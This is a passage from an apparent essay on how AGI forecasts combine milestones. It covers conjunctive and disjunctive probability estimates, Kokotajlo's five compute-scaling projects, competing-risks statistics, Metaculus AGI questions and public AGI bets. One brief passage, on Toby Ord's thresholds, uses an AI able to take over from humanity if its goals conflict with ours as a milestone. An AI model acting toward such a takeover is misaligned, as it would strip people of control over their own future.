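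Whether a condition could prove unnecessary depends largely on how a forecaster reads it. "Enough chips for whatever algorithms exist" already allows for substitution, while a fixed increase in chip production does not. The condition on running costs counts savings from both software and hardware, so the commenter later withdrew part of the criticism. The condition on robots is also hard to avoid when the definition includes physical jobs. If each of the first five conditions independently had a 20% chance of proving unnecessary when unmet, the ten-factor product would rise from 0.4% to 1.7%. Substitution on this scale matters, but the event would remain improbable without other changes to the estimate.

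The commenter also asked what the 60% for algorithms meant, since later factors seemed to cover the same difficulties. The reply was that it meant algorithms able to learn nearly any human task "with realistic amounts of time and compute". This strengthens the objection, because algorithms that meet that standard have already overcome part of the problem of learning speed and part of the problem of cost. The 40% and 16% should therefore cover only the difficulties that remain, or the forecast will count the same obstacle twice.

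The commenter and the author also disagreed about how fast an AI could learn. The commenter noted that people learn most physical skills within ten years, and expected that training 10,000 copies of an AI in parallel would cut the time needed at least tenfold. The commenter added that an AI might learn research first, then help to automate everything else. The author agreed with much of this but doubted that parallel copies would help when the AI has to learn from the physical world. A computer can simulate a board game perfectly, but makers of self-driving cars have to pay for fleets and human supervisors, and their systems were still learning more slowly than teenagers. The author was nevertheless open to a figure above 40%, though even raising it to 80% would only double the final product, to 0.8%.

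### How people judge conjunctions

The author argued in the same exchange that the low product came from uncertainty about each component, and that the critic was making the confident claims. Uncertainty about ten separate questions does make it unlikely that all ten conditions will be met. But if most of the uncertainty concerns one shared question, such as whether AI progress will be fast, the probability of meeting all ten is much higher, as in the example where ten chances of 60% gave 17%.

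Experimental evidence supports distrusting intuition here. In *On the subjective probability of compound events* (1973), Bar-Hillel asked people to choose between a gamble on a single event and a gamble on several events all happening. Their choices suggested that they overestimated the chance of all the events happening, because their estimates stayed too close to the probability of each event.

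In *Judgment under Uncertainty*, Tversky and Kahneman (1974) described people choosing between two bets. One was on drawing a red marble from a bag in which half the marbles were red. The other was on drawing red seven times in a row, with replacement, from a bag in which 90% were red. Most preferred the seven draws, although their chance of success is 0.9⁷, or 48%. Tversky and Kahneman attributed this to anchoring, in which people start from a number, here 90%, and adjust it too little. They thought the same tendency makes people too optimistic about plans that need every step to succeed.

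This is compatible with the multiple-stage fallacy. People tend to overestimate the probability of the whole event when they judge it directly, but they can underestimate it when they break it into stages, if their figures for the stages are too low or not conditioned enough on the earlier stages. Multiplication corrects the overestimate only when the factors are sound. The marble experiment supplied the factors and guaranteed that the draws were independent, whereas AI forecasters have to estimate both the factors and how they depend on each other.

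Beyth-Marom (1981), in *The Subjective Probability of Conjunctions*, tested repeated and one-off events, with and without causal links, and concluded that people use different strategies in different situations. So the size of the bias with marbles is a poor guide to its size in technology forecasts.

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders found that their product was much lower than their intuition, and they trusted the product. Working backwards is a useful check when the two differ. Someone whose direct judgement is 10% can ask which factors would have to rise to bring the average to 79%. If those higher figures look unreasonable after proper conditioning, the intuition was probably too high; otherwise, the original factors were too low.

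### The cost of running an AGI

Progress since 2023 bears most directly on the factor of 16%. The paper required software and hardware together to improve on current cost-efficiency, the efficiency of the human brain, or both, by at least 100,000-fold. If the price of computing halves every 2.5 years, as Cotra assumed, hardware improves 256-fold in 20 years. Software then has to supply the remaining 390-fold improvement, or about 35% a year.

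Cotra had expected algorithms to improve by about 30% a year, which would fall just short. Crox's 2025 assessment put the actual rate at 200%. At that rate, with the same hardware trend, the hundred-thousandfold improvement would take between eight and nine years instead of 20. This is a good reason to raise the 16%, but not to 100%. Crox's figure measures training efficiency, and a model that needs less compute to train doesn't necessarily need less to run. The rate may also fall before 2043.

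The size of the improvement required is uncertain. The commenter under *Transformative AGI by 2043 is less than 1% likely* understood the paper to equate each firing of a synapse, a connection between neurons, with one to ten million arithmetic operations. On that basis, GPT-3 should have performed like a brain of about 1,000 neurons, and programs that match human vision should have needed millions of times more computing than anyone had ever used. The author rejected this reading and said that AI was already far better than brains at some tasks. If so, the improvement required could vary greatly between jobs, and the jobs that need the most computing would determine when an AI can do nearly all jobs for $25 an hour.

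Even setting the probabilities for running costs and for the production of chips and power to 100%, with the other eight factors unchanged, would raise the forecast to only 5.4% by 2043.

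## Any one milestone is enough: Kokotajlo's five projects and thresholds joined by "or"

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders got a low probability by requiring ten conditions to all hold, but forecasters can get a high one by listing several ways to succeed, any one of which would be enough. In *Fun with +12 OOMs of Compute* (2021), Daniel Kokotajlo asked what developers could build with the ideas of 2020 and a trillion times more compute (12 orders of magnitude, or OOMs). In his scenario, computers suddenly become that much faster in 2016, so by 2020 a developer can use 10³⁵ FLOP on a project instead of the 10²³ that went into GPT-3 or AlphaStar.

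### The five projects

Kokotajlo sketched five uses for this budget. **OmegaStar** is AlphaStar made ten million times larger, to match the size of a human brain. It trains on about 30,000 video games and also learns to predict text, images and video. **Amp(GPT-7)** starts with a language model that has hundreds of thousands of times as many parameters as GPT-3. Its developers arrange many calls to the model into a kind of bureaucracy that splits up tasks and checks the results, then breed the best bureaucracies over 50,000 generations.

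**Crystal Nights** repeats evolution in a simulated world. Cotra's estimate for evolution was 10⁴¹ FLOP, so the project would have to be a million times more efficient than nature. Kokotajlo thought this might be possible by starting with large-brained land animals and breeding them for intelligence. **Skunkworks** simulates engineering designs in far more detail and improves them over a thousand generations. Engineers have already used a small-scale version of this method to design antennas for a NASA spacecraft. In **Neuromorph**, researchers scan a brain and fill in at random whatever the scan missed. They then run ten billion simulated brains for a year each, searching for one that learns.

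Kokotajlo gave a 90% chance that transformative AI would appear in this scenario by the end of 2020. His "inside view", before he allowed for unknown problems and other people's disagreement, was 99%. He thought each of the five projects would probably produce something transformative within five years.

### From 90% to a date

Kokotajlo wanted to correct one point on Cotra's curve for the compute requirement, which has its median near 10³⁵ FLOP. He didn't expect anyone to have a trillion times more compute soon. The projects are alternatives, so 10³⁵ FLOP is enough if it covers the project that needs the least compute. The chance of that goes into Cotra's model, which still treats the anchors as competing estimates of one quantity.

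*Fun with +12 OOMs of Compute* explains that someone who puts 80% of their probability below 10³⁵ FLOP, where Cotra put 50%, has to move 30 percentage points there from above it. Kokotajlo spread those points in proportion to the probability already there, which multiplies the cumulative probabilities below 10³⁵ FLOP by 1.6. The date by which Cotra gave a 30% chance then gets 48%, so the median falls a little after 2040, about ten years before hers. Kokotajlo's own estimate of 90% multiplies the probabilities by 1.8, which moves the median only about two more years earlier and raises Cotra's 8% chance by 2030 to about 14%.

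One reader objected that projects designed for 10³⁵ FLOP are no evidence about what 10²⁹ FLOP can do, just as a plan that costs a trillion dollars doesn't show that a million would be enough. Kokotajlo replied that ruling out the largest requirements should raise the probability of all the others in proportion. This is right only if the argument applies equally to all the smaller requirements. A forecaster who thinks 10²⁹ FLOP might be enough for some unrelated reason has no reason to raise that probability, and should put most of the 30 points just below 10³⁵. The median would then move by much less than ten years.

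Joe Carlsmith, who wrote a report on the risk of power-seeking AI, gave 65% for a trillionfold increase and 25% for a millionfold one. Kokotajlo guessed from this that Carlsmith would give 50% for about a ten-billionfold increase, then entered that figure in an online forecasting model and got a 50% chance by 2033.

A trillionfold increase in effective compute is also closer than it seemed in 2021. If effective compute keeps growing 10.7-fold a year, the rate in Crox's assessment, it will reach a trillion times its 2020 level in about 2032. Kokotajlo summarized Cotra's projections as reaching that level only around 2050.

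### How much five routes add up to

Suppose there are five routes to transformative AI, and each has a 20% chance of succeeding by some date. If they are independent, the chance that all five fail is 0.8⁵, or 33%, so the chance that at least one succeeds is 67%. If they always succeed or fail together, that chance is only 20%.

A shared factor gives an answer between these. Suppose that every route depends on whether present methods keep improving with scale, and that this sets each route's chance to either 40% or zero, with equal probability. Each route still has a 20% chance overall. The chance that at least one succeeds is

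0.5 × (1 − 0.6⁵) = 46%

| Number of routes, each at 20% | Independent | Shared factor (40% or zero) | Succeed or fail together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | 36% | 32% | 20% |
| 5 | 67% | 46% | 20% |
| 10 | 89% | just under 50% | 20% |
| 20 | 99% | just under 50% | 20% |

With the shared factor, no list can get past 50% however long it is, because half the time nothing on it works.

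Kokotajlo's 90% already allows for some dependence among the projects. He considered Neuromorph the least promising of the five and still gave it more than 50%. Five independent projects with a 50% chance each would have a 97% chance of at least one success.

Kokotajlo made the dependence between projects explicit after talking to people who gave lower answers. He put a 20% chance on language models no longer improving with scale, which would probably make Amp(GPT-7) and OmegaStar fail. Since they might survive even then, he put the chance of losing both at about 15%. He gave the other three an independent 30% chance of all failing, so the chance of losing all five was about 5%. He then added 10% for the possibility that learning to carry out long tasks takes too much compute whatever the method, and 5% for unknown obstacles, which lowered his answer to 80%. Three quarters of the remaining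 doubt came from obstacles that would stop every project at once, and adding similar projects would hardly reduce that doubt.

### A race between routes

The minimum can also be pictured as a race that ends when one route succeeds. A route's hazard is the rate at which it succeeds at a given moment, provided that no route has succeeded yet. For independent routes the hazards add:

h(t) = h₁(t) + h₂(t) + … + hₙ(t)

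F(t) = 1 − exp(−∫₀ᵗ h(s) ds)

If each of five routes has a constant hazard and a 20% chance of success within ten years, its hazard is about 2.2% a year and its median wait is 31 years. Together the five have a hazard of about 11.2% a year, so the median wait for the first success is 6.2 years.

When the first success comes, the chance that it came from a given route is that route's share of the total hazard at that moment. Suppose one route has a hazard of 6% a year and four others have 1% each. The fast route has a 60% chance of succeeding first, and the median wait is 6.9 years. Adding a sixth route with a hazard of 1% shortens the median wait to 6.3 years. Doubling the fast route's hazard instead shortens it to 4.3 years, so the forecaster should usually spend more effort on estimating the leading route than on finding extra ones.

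Shared factors change what a forecaster should conclude from a long wait. Suppose none of the five routes succeeds in ten years. If they are independent with constant hazards, the chance that at least one succeeds in the next ten years is still 67%. In the example with the shared factor, that chance falls to about 7%, because five failures are much more likely if none of the routes could have worked.

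### What the first arrival cannot reveal

It would be useful to learn from experience whether routes are independent. Medical statisticians face the same problem with causes of death, because when a patient dies of heart disease, no one can observe when cancer would have killed them. Tsiatis (1975), in *A Nonidentifiability Aspect of the Problem of Competing Risks*, gave each cause a "potential survival time", the age at which it would kill if it were the only risk. An observer sees only the shortest of these times and which cause it belongs to. Tsiatis proved that for any observed pattern of ages and causes, some set of independent survival times would produce exactly the same pattern, so these observations alone cannot show whether the causes are independent.

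The proof constructs those independent times. At each moment, the observer calculates the rate at which route A wins among the races still undecided, and treats it as A's hazard. Doing the same for every other route and assuming independence reproduces the records exactly. But these rates describe A only while the other routes are also still in the race, and A's hazard might have been higher or lower if it had been the only route. In the example with the shared factor, five independent routes whose hazards gradually fall would produce the same records as five dependent ones.

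The error can be large even with perfect data. Tsiatis gave an example that works equally well for two routes to AI. The chance that A has not succeeded by year s and B has not succeeded by year t is

exp(−0.1s − 0.2t − 0.02st)

On its own, A has a 63% chance of succeeding within ten years. An analyst with unlimited records of first arrivals who assumed independence would calculate 86%. The independent model would fit the records exactly, so a good fit isn't evidence of independence.

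If one route to transformative AI closed, for example because governments banned the leading method, the remaining delay would depend on how the other routes would do without it. Records of which route came first don't settle that. Heckman and Honoré showed in *The identifiability of the competing risks model* (1989) that, under certain conditions, data on other variables that affect the survival times can solve this problem. A statistician can collect such data on thousands of patients, but forecasters can't do the same for transformative AI because it will arrive for the first time only once.

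Forecasters therefore need evidence about the routes themselves. Tsiatis recommended studying the biology, and quoted another statistician who asked whether people with heart disease are more likely to die of pneumonia. For AI, forecasters could ask whether a disappointing language model makes researchers less hopeful about game-playing agents, or track how far the other routes had progressed when the first one succeeded.

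### Does a longer list always bring the date forward?

Adding a real alternative that takes no resources from the other routes can't delay the first success, but it may bring the date forward only a little, or not at all. The forecaster has to estimate how likely each new route is to succeed if all the routes already listed fail. Without that estimate, a critic might say that anyone can make AI look imminent by listing more routes, just as a sceptic can make it look impossible by listing more stages.

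In the example with the shared factor, the first route has a 20% chance of success. If it fails, the second has a 15% chance, and the next three have about 11%, 7% and 5%, each given that all the earlier ones have failed. Giving every later route 20% would mean failing to imagine a world in which the earlier routes have failed. The multiple-stage fallacy is the same error applied to earlier stages that are assumed to have succeeded.

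### One idea described five times?

Kokotajlo designed the five projects to overlap. He suggested that OmegaStar could replace GPT-7 in the bureaucracies, and that a copy of OmegaStar could do the design work in Skunkworks. All five also rely on a huge automated search to find what researchers don't know how to build.

In a comment on *Fun with +12 OOMs of Compute*, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah doubted all five projects because people don't usually design things much better than evolution does, and matching the brain with 2020's technology could well take more than a trillionfold increase in compute. If he is right, the five projects are likely to fail together.

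Shah had a separate objection to Neuromorph. The worm *C. elegans* has only 302 neurons, and he calculated that a similar search for a working worm brain would cost about $3, so he asked why nobody had managed it. Kokotajlo answered that a worm may be harder to copy per neuron, because its genes can specify each of its 302 neurons individually, which human genes can't do for billions. Shah still expected some unforeseen detail to make the project fail. That doubt applies to only one route, so it barely weakens the overall forecast if the others are sound.

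Another critic complained that the project descriptions list inputs rather than results. It isn't clear what Skunkworks would achieve beyond better engineering, or why 50,000 generations of bureaucracies would be enough. This objection weakens the estimate for every project, but it doesn't show that they are all the same. A limit on what language models can learn from text wouldn't affect Crystal Nights or Neuromorph, and the worm problem doesn't affect OmegaStar. The projects are better described as two or three partly separate bets than as one or five.

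### How people judge "or"

Experiments suggest that people make the opposite mistake when they judge alternatives by intuition. In Bar-Hillel's gambles, reported in *On the subjective probability of compound events*, people also underestimated the chance that at least one of several events would happen.

The marble experiment in *Judgment under Uncertainty* included a bet of this sort. People could bet on drawing a red marble at least once in seven tries from a bag that was 10% red, or in a single try from a bag that was half red. Most chose the single draw, although it had a 50% chance of winning and the seven draws had a 52% chance.

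Carlson and Yates, in *Disjunction Errors in Qualitative Likelihood Judgment*, found that people very often rate "A or B" as less likely than A or B alone, which is impossible. The subjects had not simply read "or" as "one but not both", and they seemed to be averaging the two likelihoods. For milestones with chances of 60% and 30%, averaging gives the equal mixture, 45%, whereas the chance of reaching either is at least 60%. So people may naturally make the mistake of using a mixture where they need a minimum.

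These findings are a reason to calculate the combined chance, but they don't establish that it is 90%. They show that people tend to underestimate the chance of at least one event happening when they know the chance of each, whereas Kokotajlo's readers had to judge those individual chances too. Most people who answered his online poll agreed with him, which surprised him and is hard to reconcile with a strong bias towards low answers in this case. However, they had chosen to take part and had just read five vivid descriptions of success.

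Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) makes an "or" argument that holds up better. Bostrom described several paths to intelligence far beyond the human level, including AI, brain emulation, biological enhancement of people and brain–computer interfaces, and argued that having several makes it more likely that at least one succeeds. An obstacle that blocks progress in machine learning need not block progress in genetics, so these paths share fewer causes of failure than Kokotajlo's five projects, which all start from more compute.

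His argument bears more on whether the event ever happens than on how soon. Suppose the fast routes have a 30% chance of all failing permanently, and a slow fallback such as emulation independently has an 80% chance of eventually succeeding. Adding the fallback lowers the probability that the event never happens from 30% to 6%. But if the fallback can't arrive before 2070, it doesn't change the probability that the event happens by 2050.

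### Definitions joined by "or"

A definition can also contain alternatives. In a 2026 essay arguing for broad timeline distributions, the philosopher Toby Ord wanted a threshold at which AI would change civilisation enough to disrupt people's plans. He gave three examples: AI could take over from humanity if its goals conflicted with ours, has made half of people permanently unemployable, or has doubled the worldwide rate of technological progress. If any one of these is enough, the threshold is reached on the earliest of the three dates.

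When Ord gave his own forecast, with a median of 2038, he loosely defined transformative AI as able to take over if misaligned *and* doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress. Taken literally, this definition is met only when the later of the two milestones arrives. Requiring both could give a much lower probability than requiring any one of several milestones. Suppose the chances by 2038 are 50% for the ability to take over, 40% for a doubled rate of progress and 20% for mass unemployability. If the three are independent, the chance of at least one is 76%, while the chance of both the ability to take over and a doubled rate of progress is 20%.

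In practice the three milestones are far from independent, because an AI capable of taking over could probably also do a great deal of research. If doubled progress happened only in futures where AI could take over, and mass unemployability only in futures with doubled progress, "any of the three" would have a 50% chance and "both of the two" 40%. Mass unemployability is the most likely of the three to happen at a different time from the other two, because it also depends on wages, laws and how quickly employers adopt AI.

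With "or", the date is also sensitive to the loosest condition. A reader of Ord's essay pointed out that people may argue for years about whether AI "could take over". Someone who interprets that phrase broadly could declare the threshold passed while employment and technological progress look normal, and the claim would stand even if neither of the other two conditions had been met. Ord agreed that his examples were vague and might not coincide. He kept them because even with a precise milestone, such as AI that can do 99% of remote jobs, he would still have to estimate how its date relates to the deadline he cares about, such as the deadline for solving alignment.

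## Counting tests passed: Metaculus's AGI questions and the Brundage–Marcus bet

People can disagree about whether AI has reached Ord's thresholds. A common remedy is to list specific tests and state how many an AI must pass. Two questions on the forecasting platform Metaculus each list four tests and require all four, so the date being forecast is the maximum of the four tests' dates. Two public bets used looser rules. One required eight of ten tasks, and the other required two of seven milestones.

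### Two lists of four tests

The Metaculus user Anthony (2020) posted the easier question, *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised, tested, and publicly announced?* The harder question is the same, but about the first "general AI system". The table compares the two questions' tests. Those for the easier question come from an early wording, Metaculus's *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised, tested*, and those for the harder question come from the copy in Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus AGI Question*.

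| | Weakly general AI | General AI |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | A Turing test of the kind that would win the Loebner Silver Prize | A two-hour adversarial Turing test with text, images and audio |
| Questions | At least 90% on Winogrande or a similar test | An average of at least 90% on MMLU |
| Exam or programming | The 75th percentile on the SAT's mathematics section, from images of the pages | At least 90% of the interview-level problems in APPS, at the first attempt |
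| Game or robot | Learning *Montezuma's Revenge* and exploring all 24 rooms in under 100 hours of play | Assembling a 1:8 scale model Ferrari from written instructions |

In a Turing test, judges hold conversations and try to tell the machine from a person. Winogrande consists of sentences in which the reader needs common sense to work out what a word refers to. MMLU is a multiple-choice test in 57 subjects, and APPS is a set of programming problems.

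In that early wording, the weak question resolves when someone demonstrates such a system, or when its developers state confidently and credibly that an existing system meets the criteria. If people disagree, the question's author and two AI experts he chooses decide by majority vote. The recorded date is the day the system and its capabilities first became public, which may be well before the vote.

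### One system has to pass them all

Both questions ask for "a single unified software system". For the weak question, Metaculus says the system should be able to, for example, explain its reasoning on an exam problem or report its progress during the game. A developer can't meet the criteria by joining four specialised programs.

This makes the milestone harder to reach than the latest of four separate dates. Suppose program X passes the conversation test in 2024 and the game test in 2029, while program Y passed the game test in 2021 and never learns to converse. By 2024 AI has passed both tests, so the maximum is 2024. But no single program has passed both until 2029. If T(s, i) is the date on which system s first passes test i, then

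min over s of [max over i of T(s, i)] ≥ max over i of [min over s of T(s, i)]

The left side takes the date of each system's last pass, then the earliest of those dates. The right side takes the date when any system first passes each test, then the latest of those dates. The left side can't be earlier, because no system passes a test before the first system to pass it. The two are equal only if some system has passed every test by the date on the right.

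AI programs have shown this kind of split. The essay *Pushing Operator to the Limit with Video Games* argues that the weak question has seemed resolved in spirit since 2020, citing GPT-3 and Agent57, a program that plays Atari games. But GPT-3 couldn't play the games, and Agent57 couldn't hold a conversation.

Forecasts also suggest that AI may pass one of the tests well before it passes all of them. In August 2025, the median on Metaculus's *When will AI be able to learn to play Montezuma's Revenge* (2021) was February 2026 for learning the game in under 30 minutes. The median for the weak question was April 2027, almost 14 months later, although that question allows 200 times as long to learn the game. The single-system requirement may explain some of this gap, and so may differences between the forecasters, since 61 people answered the question about the game and 1,674 answered the one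 about weakly general AI.

### The game and the model car

*Montezuma's Revenge* is the main obstacle for the weak question. OpenAI reported in 2023 that GPT-4 scored 700 out of 800 on the SAT's mathematics section, above the 600 that was enough for the 75th percentile in 2016. GPT-4 also scored 87.5% on Winogrande, just short of the threshold, and much stronger models have followed. Jones and Bergen reported in 2025 that judges in five-minute text conversations took GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time. A bettor in Manifold's play-money market *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?* bet against it because of the game and the single-system rule.

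In the game, the player explores a pyramid full of traps, collecting keys that open doors. According to *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options* (2026), finishing the first level requires collecting three of the four keys and visiting at least 15 of the 24 rooms. An AI could therefore skip nine rooms and still finish the level, so a recording of it finishing would not be enough to pass the test.

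Even programs built for this kind of exploration are slow. *TopoExplore* (2026) reports that a search program called Go-Explore reached the last of the 24 rooms in 62% of its runs, and that the successful runs took a median of 42 million frames. At 60 frames a second, that is about 194 hours of play, nearly twice the limit.

A general model might need much less, because its training already covers what keys and ladders are for. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, used fewer actions than the median human on 96% of levels in a set of unfamiliar interactive environments. This makes it plausible that a current model could pass, but it doesn't show that Astra would, because an Atari game also requires well-timed jumps.

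Assembling the model car is the part of the general question with the least evidence of success. By contrast, Google reported in 2023 that Gemini Ultra averaged 90.0% on MMLU. The nearest robotics result is in Clark (2026), *Import AI 466*, which describes Anthropic's attempts to have its models control a four-legged robot. In August 2025, Claude Opus 4.1 couldn't do any of the tasks alone, and people working with it took 181 minutes to complete the set. In May 2026, Claude Opus 4.7 completed all but one of them alone in under ten minutes. Fitting small parts together takes much finer control than steering a walking robot, so the car test is still open, but progress on it may be fast.

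The two-hour Turing test also remains unsettled. Judges have little time to find a weakness in a five-minute chat, and the general question's rules require judges to ask questions designed to expose the machine.

### How the medians moved

Dated copies of the two questions give this history:

| Date of copy | Median, weakly general AI | Median, general AI |
|---|---|---|
| 31 August 2025 | April 2027 | |
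| 30 October 2025 | October 2027 | June 2033 |
| 15 March 2026 | | September 2032 |
| 20 June 2026 | June 2028 | February 2033 |
| 26 July 2026 | August 2028 | October 2032 |
| October 2026 | September 2027 | November 2030 |

When Manifold opened its market, it recorded an even earlier median for the weak question, 18 October 2025. That date passed without the question resolving. Between August 2025 and July 2026, the median moved 16 months further into the future while AI was improving quickly.

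Forecasters should expect some of that delay when time passes without the event. But in all four copies from August 2025 to July 2026, the weak question's median was 20 to 25 months after the date of the copy. A milestone that stays about two years away looks like the exponential waiting time described earlier, in which the expected remaining wait stays the same however much time has passed. Although this would be a strange model of AI progress, it is a reasonable model of how long it takes for somebody to run an unfashionable test.

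By October 2026, the medians had moved earlier by almost a year for the weak question and almost two years for the general one. OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra in the meantime. In Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), the company's president, Greg Brockman, said he personally believed that OpenAI had reached AGI but left users to decide whether Astra qualified. A developer's statement could resolve the weak question, but this one wouldn't, because Brockman didn't say that Astra passes the four tests.

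The spread of these forecasts is still wide. In the October copy, the middle half of the Metaculus forecast runs from 23 September 2026 to November 2029 for the weak question, and from March 2028 to October 2036 for the general one. So forecasters gave about a 25% chance that the date for weakly general AI had already passed. This could make sense under the dating rule, if a system that is already public later turns out to qualify. It could also mean that some users hadn't updated their forecasts. Averaging these medians with other platforms' forecasts doesn't remove this ambiguity.

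### When nobody runs the test

A question of this kind resolves only when an AI has the capability and someone has demonstrated it. If the capability arrives at date C and the demonstration takes another D years, the question resolves at C + D. Suppose a capable system exists today and each year there is a 29% chance that someone runs it through the full list of tests. The median wait is then two years, even for a forecaster who is certain AI is already good enough.

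Developers have little reason to spend money on a video game from 1984. They also stop reporting scores on tests that their models find easy, so the strongest models have no published results on the tests they would be most likely to pass. The Loebner Prize contest last took place in 2019. The weak question's early wording also required the training data to contain fewer than ten SAT exams, and developers who train on much of the internet would struggle to confirm this. Metaculus has since dropped that limit.

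Even simple benchmark questions can be resolved late. A Metaculus question from 2022 asks for the best score on the easier problems in APPS, the same set that the general question uses. Metaculus had scheduled it to resolve at the end of 2025, but it was still unresolved in June 2026.

The dating rule removes only part of the delay. It corrects for a slow vote, because the recorded date can be earlier than the decision. But if nobody has played the game with the system, there is no public description of that capability from which to take a date. The general question is more flexible, since for the conversation and the model car it accepts a single demonstration that is similar enough to the one described. A betting market that copies the general question's criteria, such as Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised, tested*, is subject to the same delays.

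### Eight tasks out of ten

On 30 December 2024, Marcus and Brundage announced a bet in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* Gary Marcus is a scientist and a prominent sceptic of generative AI. Miles Brundage is a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI. Brundage wins if AI can perform at least eight of these ten tasks by the end of 2027:

| Level | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Ordinary adults | Follow a new film; follow a new novel; write short biographies and obituaries; learn almost any new video game within hours |
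| Experts | Write legal briefs without inventing cases; write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code |
| The most proficient people | Write Pulitzer-calibre books; write Oscar-calibre screenplays; make Nobel-calibre discoveries; translate mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check |

If Brundage wins, Marcus donates $2,000 to a charity that Brundage chooses. Otherwise Brundage donates $20,000 to a charity that Marcus chooses. Both have promised to donate their amounts whoever wins, so the result decides only who picks the charities. At these odds, Brundage comes out ahead on average only if his chance of winning is above 91%. The announcement warns readers not to infer Marcus's own probability from the odds.

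Under the bet, an AI can earn the point for a task even if no developer has tried it. A panel of judges decides whether each task was technically feasible by the deadline with modest resources, for example $1 million of compute and ten person-weeks of work. This gives the judges much more to decide, and they may take months to do it.

The rule on separate systems is also looser than Metaculus's. Ten completely separate systems would not count, but developers may adapt a system to a task to some degree. Marcus and Brundage left out physical tasks so that the result wouldn't depend on advances in hardware.

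The bet is still open, and its deadline is more than a year away. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* reports that Marcus was still using the ten tasks in September 2026, when he disputed a claim by Nvidia's chief executive that AGI had arrived. The article argues against this test because several of the tasks describe something closer to superintelligence. A reader of the original announcement had made the same point about the tasks involving books, screenplays and discoveries.

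Brundage can't win unless AI manages at least one of those three tasks, because the other seven aren't enough. Suppose he is certain that AI will manage the other seven and gives each of these three a 30% chance. If the three are independent, he has a 66% chance of winning. If they all succeed or fail together, perhaps because the same judges apply the same high standard, he has only a 30% chance.

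This helps explain how people can be confident about most of the list and still expect Marcus to win. In January 2025, 54 forecasters on Metaculus's *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave Brundage a 17% chance. On related Metaculus questions at the time, forecasters gave AI a 99% chance of reading a novel and reliably answering questions about it before 2030, and a 90% chance of translating arbitrary proofs before 2030.

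### The k-of-n rule

Brundage and Marcus's bet is an example of a k-of-n rule, which requires at least k of n milestones. Its date is the kth earliest arrival. With k = 1 this is the minimum, and with k = n it is the maximum. If the milestones are independent and each has probability p by the deadline, the chance of reaching at least k is

P(at least k) = Σ C(n, j) × p^j × (1 − p)^(n − j), summed from j = k to n

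where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j milestones from n.

Suppose each of ten tasks independently has a 70% chance of success. The chance of exactly eight successes is 23.3%, of exactly nine 12.1%, and of all ten 2.8%, so the chance of at least eight is 38%. Allowing up to two failures makes passing about 14 times as likely as requiring all ten.

The effect on dates is just as large. If ten independent milestones each have an exponential wait with a median of 10 years, the median wait for all ten is about 39 years, as calculated earlier. The median wait for the first eight is about 19.5 years, half as long.

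AI tasks are unlikely to be independent, because one strong general model could do many of them. Suppose a shared factor gives every task either a 50% or a 90% chance of success, and both cases are equally likely. Each task still has a 70% chance overall.

| Tasks required out of ten | Independent | Shared factor |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 85% | 69% |
| 7 | 65% | 58% |
| 8 | 38% | 49% |
| 9 | 15% | 37% |
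| 10 | 3% | 17% |

Under a k-of-n rule, dependence can raise the chance of success, as it does for a maximum, or lower it, as it does for a minimum. The average number of successes is seven in both columns, but the shared factor makes very high and very low totals more common, which raises the chance of at least eight successes and lowers the chance of at least six. A forecaster who knows the tasks are linked therefore has to compare the number of successes required with the number expected to tell which way the link moves the forecast.

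### Two milestones out of seven

Barnett and Besiroglu, in *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines*, used a much lower k. In April 2022, they were responding to a post that gave more than a 30% chance of extremely dangerous AI within three to seven years. They listed seven milestones and bet that no more than one would occur by the deadline, so two were enough for them to lose:

- a score above 80% in every MMLU subject
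- a training run that used more than 10³⁰ FLOP or would have cost $1 billion
- a score above 90% on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems
- a score above 80% on the competition-level problems in APPS
- a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad
- a robot that reliably washes dishes and puts them away
- a Tesla that drives itself with fewer than one major mistake per 100,000 miles.

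Two people accepted. Tomás B. bet $500 against their $500 on the period to the start of 2026. Nathan Helm-Burger bet $1,500 against their $500 on the period to the start of 2030, so he needed a 75% chance of winning to break even on average.

A 2-of-7 rule is easy to meet. If the milestones are independent, a 23% chance for each gives an even chance that at least two will occur. An even chance of at least eight out of ten requires a 74% chance for each. Dependence changes the 2-of-7 result only a little here. If a shared factor made every milestone's chance either 5% or 41%, with equal probability, the chance of at least two would fall from 50% to 45%.

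One reader objected that the bet didn't test the original claim, since somebody could believe in a 30% chance of dangerous AI without giving 75% to two of these milestones. Barnett answered that the milestones fall well short of AGI, so anyone who thinks AGI may be close should consider them much more likely than AGI. Another reader doubted this, writing that an AGI might take over every country and still be unable to wash dishes.

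The bet ended without a ruling. Later in 2022, after a large improvement on MATH, Barnett looked through the problems and found many of them simple. He cut his chance of winning the 2026 bet to about 50%. In March 2023 he conceded, although he thought he hadn't technically lost yet. GPT-4 had just averaged 86.4% on MMLU, but that average didn't show that it had passed 80% in every subject. Besiroglu conceded that December, and both paid.

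In a retrospective, Barnett criticised almost every item on his own list. He estimated that about 80% of the MATH problems needed no sophisticated intuition. DeepMind research had shown that a program could pass all the APPS test cases for a problem without being correct, a weakness shared by Metaculus's general question. A milestone is recorded too early when its test has flaws like these, and too late when nobody administers the test.

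He still thought that he and Besiroglu had been right about the dishwashing robot. A later reader counted the benchmark and mathematics milestones as met, leaving only the robot and the self-driving car. If the bet had required all seven milestones, it would have remained open for the same reason as Metaculus's general question, which cannot resolve until a robot builds a model car.

One reader argued that conceding the bet should make Barnett shorten his timelines again. Barnett didn't really agree, and said it might depend on what people meant by AGI. Over the previous two years, his median for AI that scores very highly on college exams had moved from about 2030 to 2025. His median for AI that radically transforms the human condition had moved from about 2070 to 2047. He attributed the 22-year gap between the two current medians partly to delays that regulation or war could cause after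 the software had become impressive.

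## Averaging different milestones: the AI Impacts survey and the AGI dashboard

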